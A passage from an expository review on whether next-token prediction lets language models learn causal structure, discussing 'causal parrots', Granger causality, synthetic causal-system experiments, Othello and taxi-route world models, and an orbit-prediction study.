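A sentence such as "wealth explains both" serves as M₂'s variable. Zečević and colleagues describe this as a possible loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, but the theorem still holds, because the data contain the causal assumptions it requires. The theorem also applies to the text as a system of its own, so a model generally could not tell from a corpus alone how people's writing would change if, say, a government banned some topic.

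According to Zečević and colleagues, a language model learns "correlations of causal facts". The question "Does altitude cause temperature?" tends to appear alongside the statement that it does, because the same physical reality underlies both. They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and stating it was the best way to reduce the training error. Such a model, which they call a "causal parrot", would also repeat false causal claims, since what people write is not guaranteed to be true.

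Proving the conjecture would require finding the causal facts in the training data and showing that they are the answers with the lowest loss. Zečević and colleagues considered both infeasible, so they tested only whether models give correct causal answers. They used GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT, and later added GPT-4. All four were released in 2023 or earlier and are long out of date.

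| Test | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 questions on everyday physics, such as why a ball rolls off a table | 61% | 11% | 19% | 92% |
| 20 questions on chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| 15 questions on short chains in ordinary or invented words | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |

On the second test, the three older models scored below 75%, which a model could have got by answering yes to every question. But OPT often just repeated the question, which suggests that low scores partly reflect a failure to answer at all. GPT-3 got all 20 questions right when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, but they gave this result little weight because the model might have been copying the pattern of reasoning in the examples.

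In another test, they asked the models about every pair of variables in six small systems with known causal graphs, using five wordings. The results were noisy, and GPT-3's graphs changed a lot with the wording. The scoring is also open to question. Three of the wordings were symmetric, such as "Are X and Y causally related?", where the right answer is yes in either order. The scoring turned those two answers into arrows in both directions and counted one as an error. For altitude and temperature, a model that answered all five wordings correctly would get exactly Luminous's figures, which include an average of 0.6 errors per wording. GPT-3 did do badly on this pair, since its figures imply that it found no link with four of the five wordings.

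The most direct evidence for recitation comes from an experiment with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Zečević and colleagues took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from it and used an OpenAI model to turn each pair, and its reverse, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To decide whether one thing causes another, they looked up the most similar statement and checked whether it was a true pair or a reversed one. This worked for all five wordings of the question about smoking and cancer, because ConceptNet contains that fact. Where they could not find a related fact in ConceptNet, the results were unreliable. The experiment shows that looking up stored facts can produce this pattern of success and failure, but not that a language model answers questions the same way, since the researchers built the lookup themselves.

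GPT-4's results are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Zečević and colleagues suspected, but could not check, that its training data included their published questions from the first two tests. They raised no such doubt about the third, where GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about invented things, such as a "Blaong", whose causes no training text could have stated. The conjecture can still hold if the general rule for chaining causes counts as one of the stored facts, but then "parrot" would also describe a student who learned the rule from a textbook and applied it to a new case.

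### A ceiling from Granger causality

A more recent argument reaches Pearl's conclusion from the mathematics of forecasting. The economist Clive Granger proposed a definition of causality that refers only to prediction. A series S Granger-causes a later event U if knowing the past of S changes the probability of U, even for someone who already has all the other information available at the time:

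P(U | everything known so far) ≠ P(U | everything known so far except S)

A falling barometer Granger-causes rain if the other records leave out air pressure, although pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain. If the records include air pressure, an accurate barometer does not improve the prediction and no longer counts as a cause. Granger's definition therefore handles measured common causes but not hidden ones. Pearl places Granger causality on the lowest rung of his ladder of causation, the level of association.

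Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, applies the definition to a language model's output. Here "everything known so far" consists of what the model's parameters store, the prompt and the text already written. If the prompt makes any difference to the next token, it Granger-causes that token. Bai infers that a model's apparent reasoning is Granger-style prediction and cannot be more than that. On this account, models still only imitate the wording of causal reasoning, even when they search through many possible answers or are trained further with rewards.

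This does not follow, because the definition is too easy to satisfy. The keys someone presses on a calculator Granger-cause the number on its display, but the calculator still does arithmetic. Similarly, a program could store the equations for the hospital where the drug helps. When a user types "treat everyone", the program replaces the doctors' rule, solves the equations and prints 70%. The input Granger-causes the output, and the program has answered an interventional query correctly. Granger causality describes how an output depends on an input and places no limit on the computation in between.

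Any limit on what a model can learn from prediction has to be derived from Pearl's hierarchy instead. Bai applies that hierarchy to a model trained only on passive, first-rung data. Text is passive because the model did not produce it by acting, but much of it is not first-rung data. Bai accepts that models have absorbed how people write about causes, and calls this mimicry. That may be right, but Granger's definition cannot be used to distinguish mimicry from reasoning.

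### Recitation and what would go beyond it

As the philosopher Tiehen explains in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, the difficulty for Pearl's original argument is that even if causes are unobservable, the word "cause" is as visible in a text as the word "red". A system that learns only which words go together can therefore learn which words correctly answer a causal question. Tiehen expected language models to eventually pass the test Pearl proposed, which is to answer causal questions about a simple story as well as a three-year-old. He considered this a fault in the test because a model could pass by relying on written results from people who can act and imagine. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but that structural causal models are still valuable.

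Whether a recited fact counts as knowledge depends partly on how strictly one defines knowledge. Zečević and colleagues distinguish knowing a causal fact from understanding it, and say that knowing alone provides neither justification nor the ability to generalise. But by their own definition, a model is causal with respect to a query if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever the answer came from. People also get most of their causal knowledge second-hand. Few people who know that smoking causes cancer have examined any data, and Pearl compares the models to pupils whose teachers learned from books. It would be odd to deny that a model knows such a fact just because it learned it from text. A better reason for doubt would be that the model asserts the opposite when someone rewords the question, as GPT-3 might have done.

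A model that can only recite known results may be unable to answer a new question. Suppose a model can recite the result of a large trial at the hospital where the drug helps: 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 55% without it. Those two figures do not determine how many would recover if the hospital gave the drug only to severe cases. A model could work this out if it had also learned that half of the patients are severe, and the recovery rates for severe and mild cases with and without the drug. Since 50% of severe patients recover with the drug and 80% of mild patients recover without it, the overall rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%. For another hospital with 80% severe cases, the model could use the same recovery rates to work out that 58% would recover if everyone were treated and 40% if no one were. It could reach these answers even if they did not appear in any text.

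Pearl has a similar standard. He told Mackenzie that a program which learns chess by playing can compare moves it has tried, but cannot infer anything about a move it hasn't tried, or work out what two interventions would do together. It would need a causal model to do either. He described such a model to causaLens as a compact encoding that generates the answers to a whole class of questions. The alternative is a list of every question with its answer.

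A stored list of experimental results soon becomes impossibly long as variables are added. In a system of 20 yes-or-no variables, an experimenter can leave each variable alone, force it to yes or force it to no, which makes about 3.5 billion different experiments. If each variable has at most two direct causes and there are no hidden common causes, the causal graph and 80 probabilities are enough to work out every result. Pearl told Peterman that faking causal reasoning therefore amounts to having it, because a faker without a causal model would need far too much memory. He thinks language models avoid the problem by taking their answers from people. That explanation works for questions people have already answered. If a language model could reliably answer new questions about a system it had just read about, including questions about combinations of interventions that nobody had written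 down, a stored list would be a poor explanation of its answers.

In the same interview, Pearl proposed a harder test, in which a system would receive raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, choose its own experiments, and find out what it could without articles from the internet. He doubted that current language models could do it. This would test the ability to discover causes, which is different from knowing them. A doctor who has never run a trial may still be able to use what she learned in medical school to say what a new treatment policy would do. But this distinction doesn't help a language model with causes that no one has yet written about. If it has only observational records, it is in the same position as a human analyst.

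## The view that text teaches causes because it reports interventions

Language models usually learn from reports of interventions as well as observations. Much of their training text comes from people who tried something and wrote down what happened. For example, medical journals report trials, and programmers describe which change fixed a bug. For this reason, several researchers who accept Pearl's hierarchy reject his earlier conclusion that a model trained only to predict must stay on the lowest rung. They think that text supplies information from the higher rungs, and that a model can learn to use it to answer questions that nobody has answered in writing.

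### Passive data and observational data

Data are passive if the learner did not produce them by acting, and observational if nobody set the variables from outside. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that passive data need not be observational. The results of an experiment, they argue, are still experimental data for someone who only reads about them. Conversely, an active learner can end up with observational data. A learner that chooses which patients' files to open is active, but the files record only what the doctors usually do.

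A model that perfectly predicts the records of a large trial at the hospital where the drug helps will give 70% recovery with the drug and 55% without it, which are the correct answers to the interventional query. The same training objective produced 58% and 70% from the ordinary records, so the improvement comes entirely from the data.

The model also needs a way to distinguish trial records from ordinary ones. Suppose it trains on 1,000 of each, all in the same format. The best prediction is 64% recovery for treated patients and 62.5% for untreated ones, which makes the drug look almost useless. If every trial record starts with the word "randomised", a perfect predictor gives 70% for treated patients and 55% for untreated ones after that word, and 58% and 70% in the ordinary records.

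Text often contains such markers, but a report that someone acted is not enough, since the doctors who gave the drug mostly to severe patients were acting too. An action works as an experiment only if whatever led to it has no other influence on the outcome, or if the text records that influence so that a reader can allow for it. A programmer who changes one line and runs the program again comes close to an experiment, because everything else stays the same. "He took the drug and got worse" is much less informative, because we don't know why he took it.

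*Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) illustrates the point with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks. She then reasons that a cake will get her into the garden whether it makes her larger or smaller, so she eats it and grows. The passage reports two actions and their results, along with some reasoning about what might happen. Books also describe many causal relationships that do not exist, including these two.

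### A network that learned 59,049 small systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested whether next-token prediction can turn such reports into causal knowledge. They used structural causal models with four variables, in which each variable follows the equation

V_j = U_j + w_jj + Σ_{i<j} w_ij · V_i

Here U_j is random noise, w_jj is a constant, and w_ij is the effect of an earlier variable on a later one. A system has ten of these weights, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems.

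The researchers described the systems in an artificial language with two types of string. Each string begins with a word for its type and four letters that name the system.

- A DATA string reports one noisy sample of the four variables. It can include up to two interventions, each marked with the word DO, such as setting V3 to −1.5.
- An INFERENCE string is a worked counterfactual. It gives one or two observed values and up to two interventions, followed by the correct mean and standard deviation of each variable.

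Suppose a system follows the equation V2 = V1 + U2, and we observe that V1 is 1.0 and V2 is 1.4. The noise U2 must be 0.4, so if V1 had been 3.0, V2 would have been 3.4. Someone who knew the equation but ignored the observation would say 3.0. Answering this counterfactual correctly requires both the system's weights and the procedure of abduction, action and prediction.

The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token of these strings. The training data included both types of string for 58,049 systems, but only DATA strings for the other 1,000. The letters in a name are arbitrary, so they contain no information about the weights. They then asked the network 10,000 counterfactual questions and compared its answers with those of a baseline that always gives the same average answer.

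| Systems | Network's average error | Baseline's average error |
|---|---|---|
| DATA and INFERENCE strings in training | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| DATA strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

These errors are for the predicted means. They are far smaller than 0.1, the finest step in which the strings express numbers.

The network could not have memorised counterfactual answers for the 1,000 systems, because its training text contained none. Butkus (2025) argued in a thread about the work that the network must have learned a general procedure for counterfactuals from the other systems, inferred the new systems' structure from their DATA strings, and combined the two. Such accurate answers are hard to explain otherwise, so the network is not a "causal parrot" in Zečević and colleagues' sense.

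Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for each system's weights inside the network. They trained linear decoders, which compute weighted sums of the network's internal activity, to read each weight at the last letter of the system's name, then tested the decoders on 1,000 systems not used to train them. From about the fifth layer, many of the weights were read with accuracy clearly above the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy reached 100% for the constant in V1's equation but never exceeded 50% for the constant in V4's. Since the network's answers were nearly perfect, it presumably keeps some of the information in a form or place that these decoders miss.

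A network may not use the information that a decoder can extract from it when producing its answers. To test this, the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity until the decoder's output for V1's effect on V2 was 1 instead of 0, using a technique from earlier work on networks trained on the board game Othello. The network's answers changed to those that would be correct if V1 did have that effect, which is good evidence that the network was using the representation.

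### What the experiment leaves open

Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that statistical prediction "may be sufficient" for causal models to emerge inside a network. Their result refutes the claim that this is impossible, but the training text was far more helpful than ordinary text is on most topics. The word DO marked every intervention, and the experimenters drew the values at random. The network was trained on about 3,000 DATA strings for each of the 1,000 held-out systems, all in the same format.

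The systems were also easy to learn. No two variables shared a hidden common cause, and effects always ran from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones. A statistician who knew this could recover all ten weights from ordinary observations by regressing each variable on the ones before it. The experiment therefore does not test whether a network can use reports of interventions to overcome confounding.

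The worked counterfactuals supplied information that no number of experiments could have, as the two coin-flip worlds showed. In the INFERENCE strings, noise always adds to a variable's value and stays the same when someone changes another variable. On the assumption that the remaining 1,000 systems work the same way, those systems' weights are enough to determine every counterfactual about them. The causal hierarchy theorem allows for such assumptions, and here the network learned them from examples, without a programmer building them in.

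Butkus lists real language models and more complex causal structures among the open questions.

### Learning how to run experiments

A model could also learn from text how to discover causes that nobody has written about. Pearl's harder test, in which a system chooses its own experiments, requires this ability. Lampinen and colleagues studied a simple version of it.

They first argued that a passive learner can succeed in principle, as long as it can act once its training is over. Suppose it watches an expert who always sets each variable in turn, notes the results and then uses them to reach some goal. The experimental part is a fixed routine, so it is easy to imitate, and carrying it out on a new system provides the information needed to reach the goal.

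The researchers then trained a network to predict an expert's actions, which is next-token prediction applied to actions. Each episode had a new system of five variables, A to E. The expert intervened on all five and then chose the best action for raising one of them. In training, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E.

The network earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had given the highest value. A follow-up found that the network had to intervene in the new system because observing it was not enough, as one would expect from Pearl's hierarchy.

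In another version, only five of the ten variables mattered in any episode, and a cue showed which five. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when the cue picked out a combination absent from training.

Explanations helped with harder tasks. In one, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and networks were rewarded for picking the object that was unique in one of these respects. In one version, the rewarded object was unique in all three, so the training data could not show which one mattered. Some networks also had to predict explanations of the rewards. Those whose explanations mentioned shape later chose by shape, and those whose explanations mentioned texture chose by texture.

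Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl found missing. Their experiment supports this, but all three explanations fit the data equally well, so a false explanation would have shaped the network's behavior as much as a true one.

They also gave the task in words to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-word prediction. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could find the answer when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so this is evidence of what the model could do with a good prompt. Chinchilla is also far weaker than current models.

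The systems studied were small, with few possible experiments and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues still expect models with some training in taking actions to develop more reliable causal strategies than models trained only passively.

### The difference-maker argument

Ordinary text doesn't label every intervention with DO. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) offers a philosophical account of how a model might still learn causes from it. The account relies on the method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in a single circumstance. If we flip one switch, leave the others alone and see a ceiling light go on, we can conclude that the switch controls the light.

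Pietsch argues that training on varied text gradually does the same with words. In the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", the last word changes if "German" becomes "French" or "dog" becomes "cat", but not if "word" becomes "token". A model that treats the wrong words as relevant will mispredict some of these sentences and have a higher loss. Given enough variety, training therefore favours a model that has identified the difference-makers. Pietsch sees the common practice of deleting repeated sentences from training data as a sign of this, because it would make little sense if models learned mainly from repetition.

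The argument depends on two conditions. Words must sometimes occur separately, because if two words always occur together, no comparison can show which of them matters. The cases compared must also agree in every other relevant respect, a condition Pietsch calls homogeneity.

In one of his examples, rain makes a street wet, and people wear raincoats in 95% of the cases when the street is wet. A model with information about both the rain and the raincoats will predict wet streets best if it ignores the raincoats. This is correct, but only if the text mentions the rain. If a text mentions only raincoats, a model that ignores them will predict wet streets less well. The hospital's records, which leave out severity, fail the homogeneity condition in the same way.

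Effects can be difference-makers too. After a sentence about a wet street, the word "rain" becomes more likely, although wetting a street does not cause rain. The method of difference therefore shows what influences the text, which may differ from what influences the world. Pietsch says that causal structure in text represents relationships in the world if the training data are "adequately chosen", and the main difficulty is meeting that condition. His argument gives good reason to expect prediction to discard misleading correlations when their true cause is also in the text.

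He also thinks that Pearl's framework does little to explain how language models learn causal structure, because the models do not use the do-calculus. But Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network appears to contain something close to a structural causal model, so Pearl's framework describes quite well what prediction can produce, at least in small networks.

### When correlations and experiments disagree

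In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested the harder case in which a hidden common cause makes the correlation misleading. In Xun's artificial worlds, X and Y are negatively correlated, but raising X raises Y. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which accounting for a third variable reverses a trend, as accounting for severity does at the hospital where the drug helps.

Xun trained small transformers, with 25.7 million parameters, on worlds of 5 to 12 variables. Each prompt contained a few records from a world and a question about what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. Xun repeated the question for five values of X and used the slope of the answers to judge whether a model had the direction of the effect right.

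Xun raised the share of interventional training data from 0 to 100% in six steps, using prompts that contained only observational records. The proportion of effects with the right direction went from 50% to 30%, 20% and then 40% for the last three steps, with no upward trend. The predicted effects more than doubled in size but kept the direction of the misleading correlation. Doing much better would have been hard, since such prompts do not determine the direction.

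Xun then compared three models that had all trained only on interventional questions. They differed in the records that came before each question, both in training and in testing. The results for 50 worlds were:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Close to no effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

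Each experimental record is a single noisy sample. Xun calculated that even a perfect line-fitting method would reverse about 9% of effects when tested on such samples, so the 4 reversals in the last row are about as many as chance would produce.

The model with mixed records reversed 19 of the 50 effects, even though its prompts contained experiments that showed the true effect. Giving it four experiments instead of two made no difference. In a test on nine worlds, erasing the observational records, without any retraining, raised its average slope from −0.09 to +0.56 times the true one, and the model got seven directions right. It had learned how to use experimental results, but the correlations in the prompt stopped it from doing so.

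Adding observational records made the model less accurate. With four experiments in the prompt, it was right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. The records' content also affected accuracy. In another comparison, the model was right in 16 of 33 worlds with genuine observations and in 25 when Xun replaced every observed value with zero.

Most pairs of variables in the training worlds had no hidden common cause, so copying the correlation usually gave a good answer and reduced the training loss. This habit grew stronger as training went on.

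Some of the results may be specific to Xun's setup. Every causal effect in training was positive, so a model could learn to answer "positive" without using the evidence. On small systems from CLadder, a test of causal reasoning that also includes negative effects, the models with experiments in their prompts nearly always answered "positive". This habit may therefore have contributed to some of the 41 correct directions. When Xun retrained the models on effects of both signs, the model with only experiments in its prompts inferred the direction from the evidence on the familiar kind of world, while the one with mixed records predicted almost no effect. On CLadder, the bias towards positive answers remained.

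The models were also small. In a version with 0.93 billion parameters, the model trained on mixed records reversed 14 of 44 effects, compared with 3 of 50 for the model trained only on experiments. But the experiments-only model predicted almost no effect in 33 worlds and got just 14 directions right, so this larger version was worse overall at using experiments. Xun's results show that a predictor can learn to use experiments and still fall back on correlations, but not how often today's much larger models do so.

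### Training language models on new causal facts

Giving a language model new text and then testing it on causes is closer to ordinary training. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 on statements about invented events with known causes. They then checked which causal statements the model assigned the highest probability.

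When the training sentences always mentioned the cause first, the model picked the right causal relation 93% of the time if the test also mentioned the cause first. It had learned the order of the words, so it was right only 2% of the time when the test used the passive form "Y is caused by X". After the researchers mixed the order, the model tended to treat whatever happened first as the cause. It did learn to rule out some causes, such as events that came too late to have had the supposed effect.

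Joshi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on counterfactuals, such as statements that one event would not have happened without another. A person who read these would conclude that the earlier event caused the later one. Llama 2 had difficulty drawing that conclusion, and larger versions did no better. This is a problem for the view that reports from the higher rungs are enough to teach causes, although Llama 2 is now several generations old.

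*On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) examined OLMo and BLOOM, two models whose training text is public. The models were more accurate about causal relations that were stated more often in that text, and their confidence in a correct relation fell as statements of the reverse became more common. Both results would be expected if the models repeat causal statements from their training text. But the relations stated most often are also likely to be those with the most reported evidence in the text, so the results do not rule out learning from that evidence.

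A study at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, used a similar design to separate what models learn from what they can do with it. The researchers created a causal world with yes-or-no variables, described it in text, and trained language models further on the descriptions. The models learned individual mechanisms and could handle shifted conditions if their training included some examples of those conditions. They had trouble combining mechanisms into new chains, handling new kinds of scenario, and applying knowledge from one type of task to another. The researchers conclude that current models learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole.

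Butkus and Kriegeskorte's much smaller network did combine a system's parts correctly. It was trained on tens of thousands of systems of the same form, with worked answers for nearly all of them. The difference in results may therefore come more from the training examples than from any general limit on prediction.

### When prediction has taught interventional answers

In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated data from many causal structures, including the results of interventions. From only observational data on a new simulated system, the network could accurately estimate the effects of interventions without being given the causal graph. This seems at first to break Pearl's rule.

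Such a network does this by relying on what its training systems had in common. It would have to give the same answer for the two hospitals with matching records, and would be wrong about at least one of them. It can be accurate on average as long as new systems resemble the simulations, but observational data alone cannot show whether they do.

Across these studies, prediction has led to correct interventional answers under the following conditions:

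- **Interventions in the data.** The training data included the results of interventions, or showed an expert carrying them out. For Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the learner also had to be able to intervene in the new system.
- **A way to recognise them.** A word such as DO, or the format of the data, separated values that someone had set from values that had merely occurred.
- **Many related systems.** The new system had the same general form as those in training, so assumptions learned from the old ones held for the new one. Without this, even perfect data on interventions would not have settled the counterfactuals in Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment.
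- **Examples of the reasoning.** Worked answers, demonstrations or explanations showed how to get from evidence to a conclusion. Llama 2 had statements about events but no examples of what to infer from them, and mostly inferred the wrong things.
- **No strong competing correlation.** Xun's models used experimental results well when the prompt contained nothing else, and often failed when it also contained misleading observations.

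Ordinary text meets some of these conditions much better than others. It contains many reports and explanations of interventions. But articles about a drug often discuss a trial alongside records of ordinary use, the kind of mixture that misled Xun's models. A careful writer will explain why the two disagree, but Xun's prompts contained no such explanation.

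## Does accurate prediction bring knowledge of the mechanism?

Even without confounding, an accurate predictor might not know what an action would do. In a board game, the list of moves so far determines the position exactly, and no hidden factor influences both a move and its result. A network could predict the moves well without learning the rules that connect them. Researchers have tested for this with games, street maps and planetary orbits, because in each case they know the true mechanism and can compare it with what the network has learned.

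### Finding a board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move from the previous ones. It received only the names of squares, such as C5, with no information about the board, colours or rules. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves.

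To look for a board inside the network, they trained probes, small models like Butkus and Kriegeskorte's decoders, to read from its activity whether each square is empty, black or white. Even an untrained network's activity carries some information about the moves, so a probe's error on the trained network has to be compared with its error on an untrained one. A probe with one hidden layer misread 1.7% of squares in the trained network and 26.2% in an untrained one. Linear probes misread at least 20% in the trained network, not much better than 27% in the untrained one.

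The linear probes failed because Li and colleagues had trained them to identify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and does not record its colour directly. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time.

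To check that the network uses this board, both teams edited its activity to represent a board with one disc altered, then tested whether the network predicted the legal moves on the altered board. Butkus and Kriegeskorte later made similar edits to causal weights. Li and colleagues counted an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59, so the predictions cannot have come from remembered games. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a vector to the activity at each layer.

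The board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than it worked out the complete board. More of the empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the researchers suggest that the network also has simpler methods that don't need the whole board. Editing the board still changed the network's predictions at that stage, so the network seems to use several methods at once.

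### Reading a causal graph from attention

A causal graph of a game would show which earlier moves made a later one possible. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to read such a graph from a transformer's attention weights.

Their method starts from a linear structural causal model. If the matrix G contains the direct effects of the variables on one another, then the total effects, including those that pass through other variables, are

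(I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + …

Here I is the identity matrix, and each further term adds the paths with one more step. Rohekar and colleagues assume that the rescaled attention weights in the last layer are these total effects. They use the weights to calculate how strongly the tokens should correlate, test which pairs become independent once other tokens are held fixed, and draw the graph that those independences imply. In one Othello game, the graph shows the first and second moves as causes of the fourth. This matches the board, where the fourth move was legal only because the first had flipped one disc and the second had placed another.

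The method needs strong assumptions. Effects must be linear, with independent, normally distributed noise. Once a token's direct causes are known, it must be independent of everything except its own effects, and faithfulness must hold. The method also fits a separate causal model for each sequence and each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in the layer, so each model describes the moves of one game, not the rules of Othello. Attention captures correlations and on its own supports only the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, as Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge, so any conclusions about the higher rungs depend on the method's assumptions.

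The researchers tested the method on networks trained on real Othello and chess games, giving them games of random legal moves unlike the training data. The networks were more likely to continue with a legal move when the independence tests gave a clear graph. Switching off the attention heads with the clearest graphs also did more damage than switching off those with the least clear ones. But an unfamiliar position could make the attention messier and the next move worse without either causing the other. Switching off a head also removes everything it does, so the damage may not come from losing the graph. The results link a network's mistakes to disorder in its attention, but they are much weaker evidence that it uses a causal graph to choose moves.

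### Taxi routes and forced detours

Legal moves are weak evidence of a correct model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game like Connect 4 with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. For systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules, they proved that a model has recovered the whole system if it correctly identifies the legal next steps after every legal sequence. But a model that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of the system.

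One test used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Transformers learned to predict the next turn in a taxi route, given the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One transformer trained on shortest paths, another on paths that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and a third on random walks. All three nearly always chose a legal turn, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from each of them more than 90% of the time.

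The researchers then checked for two properties that a correct map guarantees. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations (compression), and routes that lead to different situations should allow different continuations (distinction). Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones. Each detour is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

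| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The shortest-path routes contained no wrong turns, so the training loss did not constrain what the network would predict after one. Random walks are more like a randomised experiment, because chance picks each turn. The random-walk network also had 39 times as much data as the shortest-path network. The noisy shortest-path network had 14 times as much but did no better, so the variety of the routes probably mattered more than their number. The pattern was the same in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both measures and handled forced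 moves, whereas the network trained on a much smaller set of championship games failed.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan. They concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the street map.

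Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could identify nearly every intersection from the network's activity. They then edited that activity to put the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. In 200 sampled cases, the network chose the turn that would complete the trip from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections instead.

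The network made illegal turns because it sometimes lost track of where the taxi was. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space of about 244 dimensions, so their codes overlap. The signal for the current intersection is normally strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter, but it becomes much weaker when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Another intersection's code can then dominate and lead to a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's actual location. Such positions were very rare in the training routes but made up 5.4% of those in the test behind the strange map.

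When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%. This is good evidence for their explanation, although more than a quarter of the routes still failed. In the shortest-path network, however, the same method could reliably identify only 13% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues' linear probe had been right 91% of the time, so such results depend heavily on the probe and the scoring. The original conclusion was therefore about right for the networks trained on direct routes but too strong for the one trained on random walks.

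### Orbits and the law of gravity

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on this data, which came to 20 billion tokens, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999).

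Kepler's ellipses could achieve that too, so the researchers needed a different test. Any learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to fill the gaps in its data in some ways rather than others. A physicist with a few measurements of some new quantity would expect it to depend on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. If a network has learned the same mechanics, further training on a few examples should lead it to generalise in the same way. Vafa and colleagues call their test of this an inductive bias probe. For a system with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

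1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network further on 100 examples with these labels.
3. Record the labels it predicts for new inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

Write φ(x) for the true state of an input x, and m(x) for the label that the retrained network predicts. The probe has two measures:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

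R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is high if inputs in the same state get the same label. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is high if inputs in different states often get different labels. Both scores are needed because a network that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

The state of an orbit is continuous, so for the solar systems they used linear functions of the state instead of labels. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

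They also trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

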